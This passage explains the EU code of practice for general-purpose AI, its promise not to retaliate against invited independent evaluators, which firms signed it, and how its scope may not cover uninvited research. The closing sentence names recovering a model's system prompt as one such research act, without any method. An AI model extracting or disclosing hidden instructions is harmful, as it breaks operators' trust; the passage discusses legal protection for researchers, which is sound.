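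European rules go somewhat further. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators to whom they give access, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter, but Meta declined. The chapter covers evaluations of severe risks from the most capable models, so it does not clearly protect someone who measures a model's width, extracts a novel from it or recovers its system prompt without the company's invitation.
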